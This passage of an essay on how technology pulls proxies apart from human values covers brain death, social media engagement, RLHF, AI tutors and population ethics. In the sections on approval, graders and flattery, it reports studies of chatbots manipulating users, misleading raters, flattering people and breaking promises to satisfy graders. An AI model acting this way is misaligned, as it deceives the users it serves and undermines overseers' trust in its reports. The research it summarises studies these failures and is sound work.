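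In NRP, doctors declare death by the circulatory standard, but the network's safety advice shows that the practice relies on the brain standard to guard against a mistake. In HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a letter of May 2026, the network's president told surgeons not to give paralysing drugs, because these could hide an attempt to breathe. If a donor shows signs of life, the team must return the donor to the doctors who had been providing care. A heartbeat that depends on the pump doesn't count as a sign of life, but an effort to breathe does, because it suggests that the brain is working. The 1981 law accommodated both standards without ranking them, and NRP has made it much harder to avoid ranking them.

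### Longer life and better health

Ventilators are an extreme example of medicine prolonging life without restoring health. Across whole populations, the gap between how long people live and how long they stay healthy has also widened gradually. In a 2024 article in JAMA Network Open, Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic compared life expectancy with healthy life expectancy in 183 countries. The average gap grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019, and it was 2.4 years wider for women than for men. The United States had the widest gap, at 12.4 years.

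The calculation weights these years by the severity of each illness, so ten years with a condition that statisticians rate as a 20 per cent loss of health count as two lost years. Some of the gap could therefore reflect better diagnosis or a change in how severe people think a condition is.

The gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy has grown mostly because people live longer. According to the World Health Organization, life expectancy rose from 66.8 to 73.4 years between 2000 and 2019, and healthy life expectancy rose from 58.3 to 63.7. The gap was about 13 per cent of life expectancy in both years.

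Researchers have disagreed about the trend since the 1970s. In 1977 the psychiatrist Ernest Gruenberg argued that medicine was making populations sicker by keeping people with chronic diseases alive, for example by curing the pneumonia that used to kill them. In 1980 James Fries, a doctor at Stanford, predicted instead that healthier habits would delay illness by more than they delayed death, so people would be ill for less time. Fries and colleagues later followed 1,741 former students of the University of Pennsylvania into old age. Disability began more than five years later among those who didn't smoke, stayed slim and exercised than among those with the worst habits. But the study doesn't show whether the population as a whole now spends less time ill.

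A wider gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy needn't mean that anyone is worse off. Suppose a man who would have died of a heart attack at 60 instead lives to 80 with a condition rated as a 20 per cent loss of health. He gains 20 years of life and 16 of healthy life, so the gap grows by four years. The gap can also narrow when people are worse off. Between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years and healthy life expectancy by 1.5, so the gap narrowed by about 0.3 years.

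Health and length of life have therefore risen together in this century, but medicine can now prolong the lives of people who have very little health. Some people don't want to be kept alive in that state, and in 1976 California became the first American state to let them refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. This partly restored the old link between being very ill and dying.

### Theories of how technology changes values

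The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, following John Dewey, treat values as tools that people carry over from old moral problems to new ones. If people's reactions to a new situation don't fit their existing values, they have to work out why. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), van de Poel describes three possible results:

- People reinterpret a value for one case only. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made others uneasy even when it wasn't recording, so privacy in that setting came to mean more than control over information.
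- The new interpretation spreads. People came to want a right to be forgotten after old photographs on the internet cost some of them their jobs.
- A new value emerges, as sustainability did from the 1980s in response to environmental damage.

Brain death looks most like the second of these, because a standard for a few patients in intensive care also came to apply in criminal and inheritance law. The right to refuse life support may be closer to a new value, although people had objected to unwanted treatment before.

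Nickel adds that groups within a society can change in different directions, and that individual confusion helps explain why some disputes end in stalemate or arbitrary compromises. The failed attempt to revise the American law fits this account well. Nickel's theory is about the values people hold, and doesn't imply that technology changes what is truly valuable.

Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms help explain how the ventilator had these effects. It gave doctors a new option and the power to decide when to stop using it. It also changed what relatives saw. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator is warm, has a pulse and seems to be asleep, so the family may find the doctors' definition of death very hard to believe.

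### Discovering a value or forming one

Some evidence suggests that people discovered what they had cared about all along. The petitioner in Arkansas thought of the "power to will" as the mark of a living person eleven years before the Harvard report. The medieval philosopher Maimonides had argued that the twitching of a decapitated body was not a sign of life. In both cases, someone applied an existing idea of death to an unusual body.

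Other evidence suggests that many people had no settled view of what death was. Beecher changed his mind repeatedly while drafting the report. De Georgia cites a survey in which most American neurologists had no consistent explanation of why brain death was death, although they had presumably accepted it for years. Countries that began with much the same practice adopted different rules. In Japan, for example, brain death counts as death only for people who have chosen that definition in order to donate organs. Perhaps people like Schwab or McMath's parents already knew what they meant by death, while many others decided under pressure from full wards and waiting lists.

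This matters to anyone who tries to learn human values from past judgements, including AI developers. The rules "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has stopped" would fit almost every death certificate from before 1950 equally well. More certificates of the same kind would hardly help to distinguish the two rules, but a beheading might, since the heart can keep beating briefly afterwards.

Asking about imaginary cases such as the severed head can reveal people's values only if those values are already definite. If they aren't, asking may influence the values people eventually form. Judgements made after 1968 would also be hard to interpret, because they might reflect what people valued or only the standard that doctors had taught them to accept.

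van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, recommend designs that would still be good enough if people came to understand a value differently. For burial this is easy, because waiting until a person is dead on every view costs almost nothing. For organ donation it is much harder, since the organs deteriorate while the doctors wait.

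## Social media, chatbots and AI tutors: use, approval and benefit

Companies that run apps and AI systems mostly judge what users want by counting clicks, minutes of use and thumbs-up ratings, and they change their products to increase these numbers. This serves users well if they spend the most time on what benefits them most and approve of true answers. Researchers have tested whether these conditions hold, often by randomly assigning people to use a product or stay off it.

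### Reading welfare from choice

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, which means working out what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys pears when apples are also for sale, the shopper presumably likes pears at least as much as apples. The method requires consistent choices, so the shopper shouldn't choose apples over pears the next day. Sensible people sometimes break such rules. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a guest would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

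Inferring people's welfare from their choices requires the further assumption that they choose what is best for them. But people also choose for the sake of their children, principles or traditions. The encyclopedia concludes that preferences can't be tied closely to both choice and welfare. Paul Samuelson, the economist who proposed revealed preference in 1938, had warned a year earlier against drawing conclusions about welfare from his model of how people weigh the present against the future.

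The assumption that people benefit from what they use does little harm for umbrellas, because the easiest way to sell more of them is to make them cheaper or better at keeping people dry. But a social media company can test thousands of versions of its app and keep whichever one people use for longest. People may use that version longer because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

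*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. The paper's model shows that things can go wrong even when the company cares only about its users' happiness.

In the model, a user reads posts one at a time. With probability *p*, a post is so gripping that the user goes straight on to the next without deciding to. Otherwise the user stops to think, and leaves if they have had enough. As a result, the user reads on average *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts than they wanted. Suppose each wanted post is worth 2 to the user, each unwanted post is worth nothing, and reading any post takes time that would otherwise be worth 1.

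| Chance of reading on without deciding (*p*) | Posts wanted | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 29 | −9 |
| 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

A company that sees its users reading 19 posts instead of 10 can't tell whether they now get almost nothing from a visit or nearly twice as much as before. If *p* rises to 0.95, a visit does more harm than good, and a user who realises this will stop coming, so the company would see use climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

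Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people used with what they said they wanted. For each of 806 Twitter users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favoured posts it predicted people would share, reply to or linger over, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm turned on. But users rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest posts, and rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts were also much angrier and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

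When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry but also contained fewer posts from the other side of politics. If people benefit from hearing their opponents, then ranking posts by what users say they want can also conflict with what benefits them.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate how much of their own social media use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their screen time.

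Researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than people who were never offered the money, so part of the use was habit.

Another group could set daily limits on each app. They were not paid to do so, but 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Like the demand for drugs that reduce appetite, this demand for limits is hard to explain if people were happy with their existing choices.

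From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of people and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably made these more effective. On the other hand, the experiment took place before short videos made up much of social media.

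People can use something too much and still be better off for having it. The researchers value the harm from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Cutting back improved wellbeing only slightly. An overall index rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group and by 0.04 in the group with limits, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement was in concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly in either group.

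### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Larger experiments have found similarly small effects when people leave a platform altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would know they were in a deactivation study.

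People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes. A gain of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and the emotional state of young Americans worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022.

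The effects may have been small partly because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. An earlier four-week Facebook experiment had found a slightly larger improvement of 0.09. But PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a pooled analysis in which giving up social media had no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

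Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch think such trials miss most of the harm. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), they argue that the damage is large enough to show up in whole populations. Felton (2026) explains how the trial results and this claim could both be right. In a typical trial, one person quits while all their friends carry on, so the trial can't show what would happen if a whole generation had never joined. Someone who leaves alone may even lose touch with people.

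*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to testing this. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so most students on a campus gained access together. The paper compared colleges before and after Facebook arrived and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. The effect is bigger than in the largest deactivation experiment but still modest, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed when the rollout began.

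### Users who would pay for a platform to disappear

People can value a platform only because others are on it, so leaving alone can be very different from leaving together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on each.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer picked the offer at random, so students had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to have all participating students at their university leave, including themselves.

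| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Using TikTok makes the average user $55 better off than they would be as the only person not using it, but $24 worse off than they would be on a campus where nobody used it. If both figures are right, the average user would be $79 worse off as the only non-user than on a campus without TikTok. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, students most often cited fear of missing out.

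This can happen even if no one lacks self-control, because each student may be choosing correctly given what the others do. Revealed preference therefore mismeasures the platform's value even when users are perfectly rational. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that the situation also gives companies a reason to make life worse for non-users, since this raises demand just as improving the product does.

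The prices deserve some caution. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The researchers promised to shut the platform down across a campus only if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. That was unlikely, because the company that found the participants had registered only about 7 per cent of students at these universities. Still, participants in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45 per cent. General dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the results, because students answered differently about map apps, which they wanted to keep even if everyone else would lose them too.

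If nobody wants to leave social media first, people can solve the problem by agreeing to leave together. Over 145,000 American families have signed the Wait Until 8th pledge, promising not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. A family's pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. By May 2026 at least 37 states had also restricted phones in schools, and Australia bans under-16s from the main platforms. Such rules may let children have both company and peace of mind, though a ban also removes whatever isolated children gain from finding friends online.

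### Training on approval

Chatbots raise the same problem, except that the proxy is approval rather than use. A language model that has only learned to predict text is not especially helpful, so developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for what the raters would like, which is itself a proxy for what would be good for the user.

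An early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured what happens when developers optimise too strongly for this score. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised a chatbot's answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

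In the simplest method, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The true score then follows the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β is how quickly this improvement wears off. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reaching large distances this way takes enormous effort, since *d* is about 2.4 when *n* is 1,000 and only 3.2 when *n* is 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

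Random error in the proxy would have slowed the improvement without reversing it, so the smaller models must have been systematically wrong. But the true score also came from a model, so the experiment shows how one proxy departs from another, not how either relates to people's interests.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval, then gave real people a few minutes to judge whether its answers to questions about a long text were right. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones about 24 percentage points more often than before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these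 users would reward manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those few while behaving well towards everyone else.

### Doing what the grader rewards

Some training now relies on automated graders, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests. A model trained this way could learn either to do what its developers want or to do whatever gets good marks. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Soares illustrated this difficulty with early humans and birth control.

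Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while the leaders of OpenAI, which developed the model, preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing tasks. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished. A model that cares only about what its developers want should keep the promise more often when they prefer honesty, while a model that pursues good marks should keep it more often when the grader rewards honesty.

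The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

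The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also tended to side with the grader over users and developers across 14 other coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a model that had learned during training to cheat on tests of its code. The documents about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

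Because the o3 versions had no safety training, the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The method also depends on the documents changing what the model believes. But in the late version, honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader wanted, and ordinary tests that reward honesty could not have revealed this.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone for stopping their medication.

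OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the favourable numbers.

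Users noticed the flattery almost at once, so people can approve of individual flattering answers and still dislike a model that flatters them. But many were also fond of GPT-4o, even without the April update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make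 up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found much the same in politics. After brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. They enjoyed these conversations more than ones with a chatbot that challenged them, and they considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the challenging one biased.

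Flattery is much older than computers, and kings often had trouble getting honest advice. But most people have friends who eventually tire of agreeing with them, or who know the other person in a quarrel. Comforting conversations with these friends often also help people mend a friendship. A chatbot gets only one side of the story, can keep agreeing indefinitely and costs almost nothing to use, so it can provide comfort without helping to mend the friendship.

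### Company from a chatbot

Many people talk to chatbots for company, and in the short term this seems to help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports that talking to a companion app reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred each day over a week.

Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, with different voices and topics. By the end, people who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonely, because everyone in the trial used one and lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

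*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports a trial that avoids this problem. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned 3,532 people to different versions. People found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first, but the appeal faded over time, even as their attachment and their intention to seek a chatbot's company in future grew. As with the crisps in Kleinberg's example, they wanted more of it while enjoying it less. A month of regular conversations brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

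In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (2026), Li and colleagues had first-year students in Canada exchange daily messages for two weeks with either a student they had never met or a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend. A third group kept a short diary. Only the students who wrote to another student became less lonely than the diary writers. The human partners had no training in being supportive and could presumably be dull or slow to reply, but a stranger at the same university can also become a friend.

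Some companion apps are designed to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. About two-fifths of the time, the app tried to delay them, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, but a company that measured success by message count would still have counted these replies as successful.

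### Finished work and learning

Teachers set homework so that pupils will learn from doing it. When pupils did the work themselves, a page of correct answers was fairly good evidence that they had learned something. They could always copy from a friend, but the friend had to be willing and to know the answers, whereas a chatbot can provide a finished page in seconds.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised maths in four sessions and then sat an exam on the same material without help. During practice, one group had an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, using solutions and advice that their teachers had written. A third group had only their notes and textbooks.

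| | Practice scores, compared with pupils without AI | Exam scores, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary assistant got more practice questions right but learned less from them. They often just asked for the answer, and they did not realise afterwards that they had learned less. The tutor prevented this harm but did not improve exam results, even though it more than doubled practice scores. Even with a well-designed tutor, practice scores were a poor guide to how much pupils had learned.

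Three trials from 2026 tested AI tutors over longer periods, and their results disagree.

Google DeepMind reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after teachers led classes in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini for eight weeks. This is more than pupils typically gain in a year, and would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

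In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with a built-in AI tutor. Pupils made small gains, but Khan Academy had produced similar gains without the tutor. The tutor probably added little because pupils hardly ever used it. It helps only pupils who ask for help, so it can't do much for those who would rather get on with the exercise.

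The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026), compared classes taught by 30 instructors in the same course at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Grades are an imperfect measure of learning, and with so few instructors, a handful of unusual classes could have affected the result. But the effect is large and in the opposite direction from the one in Sierra Leone.

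The trials differed in the pupils' age, the subject, the tutor and what pupils would otherwise have been doing. A good tutor may help more where classes are large and books are scarce than at an American university. Teachers in Sierra Leone also decided when and how pupils used the tutor, while students elsewhere could mostly decide for themselves. Bastani's results suggest that this difference matters, because pupils who could choose how to use an assistant tended to use it to finish the work.

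### Target, design or capability

Several of these experiments changed what a system pursued, or how it behaved, without changing its capability. Both assistants in the Turkish school ran on GPT-4, and every companion in Kirk's trial was a version of the same model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was no more powerful than the version it restored. In each case, how much people benefited, or how well that benefit matched their use and approval, depended on the system's target or design.

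Choosing a better target doesn't always lead to a benefit for users. The companies behind AI tutors presumably want pupils to learn, but pupils in Tennessee still ignored the tutor. A social media company that showed students exactly what they wished to see could still leave them in Bursztyn's trap, since they stay because everyone else is there.

The evidence on capability is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and the true score was about as large. Larger reward models, which predict approval better, raised the true score. The amount of optimisation pressure mattered more than the size of the chatbot. Højmark found that later versions of o3 followed the grader more, which may be an effect of capability. But the later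 versions were both more capable and more heavily trained on graders' scores, and the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

These effects still required a certain level of capability. Nobody could rank millions of posts for each reader before computers were fast and cheap, and no machine could do a pupil's homework on demand before language models. We have already reached those levels, and people's comfort has diverged from their friendships, and pupils' marks from their learning, with existing technology. More capable systems could widen these gaps. GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems in the Turkish school correctly, which limited how much of a pupil's work it could do, while current models can solve nearly all problems of that kind.

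Approval could also become a worse guide to truth as chatbots take on questions that would take an expert weeks to check. In Wen's experiment, people had a few minutes to check each answer and often missed mistakes they could have found with more time. With harder questions, raters will increasingly have to judge answers by how convincing they sound. Developers can give raters better tools or use computer-checked proofs where the subject allows it, but such proofs can't settle questions like whether to apologise to a friend.

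## Capabilities not yet reached: perfect pleasure, easily made minds and the end of necessary work

Every separation described so far was partial. Someone who lives on crisps still gets full, and someone who talks to a chatbot all evening still has to sleep. A defender of the threshold claim can therefore accept that human values have begun to separate, but argue that the separations worth worrying about are still to come. The best case for this rests on three imagined capabilities: pleasure without anything else, minds that anyone can make or copy, and a world in which no task needs human effort.

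### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that the experience wasn't real. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose experiences for the next two.

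Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who floats in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have designed. If refusing is reasonable, pleasure can't be the only thing that makes a life go well.

People who want the feeling of friendship mostly have to get it from friends, so they don't need to ask whether they value the feeling or the friends. Nozick's experience machine would provide the feeling without the friends. Nobody can build one, but his description of it in a book was enough for readers to distinguish the two and disagree about the machine.

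When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 77 per cent said they would not enter the experience machine and 13 per cent said they would. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that such answers show people's attachment to whatever life they already have. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, and even when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half chose to leave. If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them would have chosen the life in Monaco.

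Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of his students refused Nozick's original offer, but many gave reasons that Nozick had meant to exclude, such as the risk that the machine would break down. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine without knowing it, opinion split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine.

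So dislike of tanks and sudden change explains much of the refusal, but probably not all of it. Many people still chose reality for the stranger, who had no familiar life to protect. The surveys also suggest that people who grew up with milder versions of the machine might accept the full one more readily. It would then be hard to tell whether they had discovered what they already valued or their values had changed.

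### Electrodes and opioids

Brain stimulation is the closest existing thing to Nozick's machine. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. In later experiments, some rats pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour, and some starved when they had one hour a day to choose between food and stimulation.

A few people have had similar electrodes. In 1986 doctors described a woman whose stimulator, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the fingertip she turned the dial with.

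It is less clear how much pleasure the current gave. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly different systems in the brain. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and brain stimulation that makes them eat far more doesn't increase the licking. The woman's sore finger shows how much she wanted the stimulation, but she may not have enjoyed it as much. Existing electrodes may therefore have done more to separate wanting from pleasure, as some processed foods and companion chatbots do, than to separate pleasure from the other things people value.

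Other people also limited the use of such devices. A German man with a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety found that a higher voltage made him happier. He asked his doctors to leave it somewhat higher than his treatment required, and they refused.

Opioids affect far more people. Humans have taken opium for thousands of years, but chemists have made opioids steadily cheaper and more potent. They isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century and, around 1960, developed fentanyl, which is 50 to 100 times as strong. Nearly 80,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids in 2023.

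Many users give up health, work and family for these drugs, so existing technology has already separated pleasure from other goods. But the body adapts, so the same dose soon produces less pleasure, and many regular users take the drug mainly to avoid withdrawal. The attraction also depends on what else people have. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 5 per cent were addicted again within a year of coming home.

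A perfect pleasure would have to last, leave the body unharmed and be better than anything a good life offers. No existing drug or device does all of this. A technology that did would be a new kind of capability, unlike a stronger version of fentanyl.

### Minds made to order

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the best outcome has the most total wellbeing. On the average view, it has the most wellbeing per person. On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so making people happier is good, but creating additional happy people is not good in itself.

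These views seldom conflict in daily life. A vaccination campaign raises total and average wellbeing and benefits the people who get the vaccine. Creating a person is rarely an easy alternative to helping one, because a child requires a pregnancy and about two decades of care. Now suppose a society of 1,000 people, each with a wellbeing of 50, can run minds on computers and has the resources for only one of three projects.

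| Project | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing | Gain for each existing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve existing lives | 80,000 | 80 | 30 |
| Create 1,000 minds with a wellbeing of 200 | 250,000 | 125 | 0 |
| Create a million minds with a wellbeing of 1 | 1,050,000 | 1.05 | 0 |

The total view favours the million minds, the average view favours the thousand, and person-affecting views favour the people who already exist. The total view implies that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better, which Derek Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion". Critical-level views avoid this by measuring each new life's wellbeing against a set level and counting lives below it as negative. If that level is 5, creating the million minds is much worse than doing nothing.

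People cannot yet make human minds to order, but farmers have long bred animals that way, and the same dispute arose over the animals. In 1896 the writer Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig had a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. The campaigner Henry Salt replied that it makes no sense to compare a pig's existence with its never having existed. Stephen's remark fits the total view and Salt's reply fits a person-affecting one. They were disagreeing about population ethics more than a century ago, but most people could ignore the question because it was only about pigs.

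Minds that run as software would add a new difficulty, because people could copy them. Suppose a company copies Anna's mind twice and deletes the original. If Anna survives as both copies, the company has perhaps done her no harm. If she survives as neither, it has killed one person and created two others. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that such cases seriously challenge person-affecting views, because on those views our duties can depend on whether two minds are the same person.

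People might also disagree about whether a digital mind's life was going well. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of minds with strong desires but few conscious experiences. If such a mind never got what it wanted, its life would go badly if wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences, but a hedonist would see almost nothing to worry about. This question hardly arises for humans, because people with strong desires are conscious too.

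### A future of copies

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that almost every existing theory of population ethics favours the same strange future, in which people find whichever life or experience produces the most wellbeing for the resources it uses, then make endless identical copies of it. Many people would rather have a world of varied lives, even if each was slightly less happy.

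MacAskill proposes that each additional life of the same kind adds less value than the one before. In his replies to readers, he stresses that the decline is slow, so a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first. The proposal is harder to apply to suffering. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that if the badness of repeated suffering also levels off, a billion tortured lives could count for about as much as a trillion. If it doesn't, a tiny chance of enormous suffering can outweigh everything else. *The Reified Referent*, a response from a writer who cares most about reducing suffering, adds that valuing variety may encourage people to create a wider range of experiences, including worse ones.

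Cosmos Institute also objects that MacAskill values variety for the wrong reason. Following John Stuart Mill, it holds that people find out which lives are good by living differently and comparing the results, so no theorist could identify the best life in advance. On this view, a society that copied one life would stop learning whether it had chosen well. That is a good reason to keep variety while people are still learning, but it helps less in deciding whether variety would matter if they ever finished.

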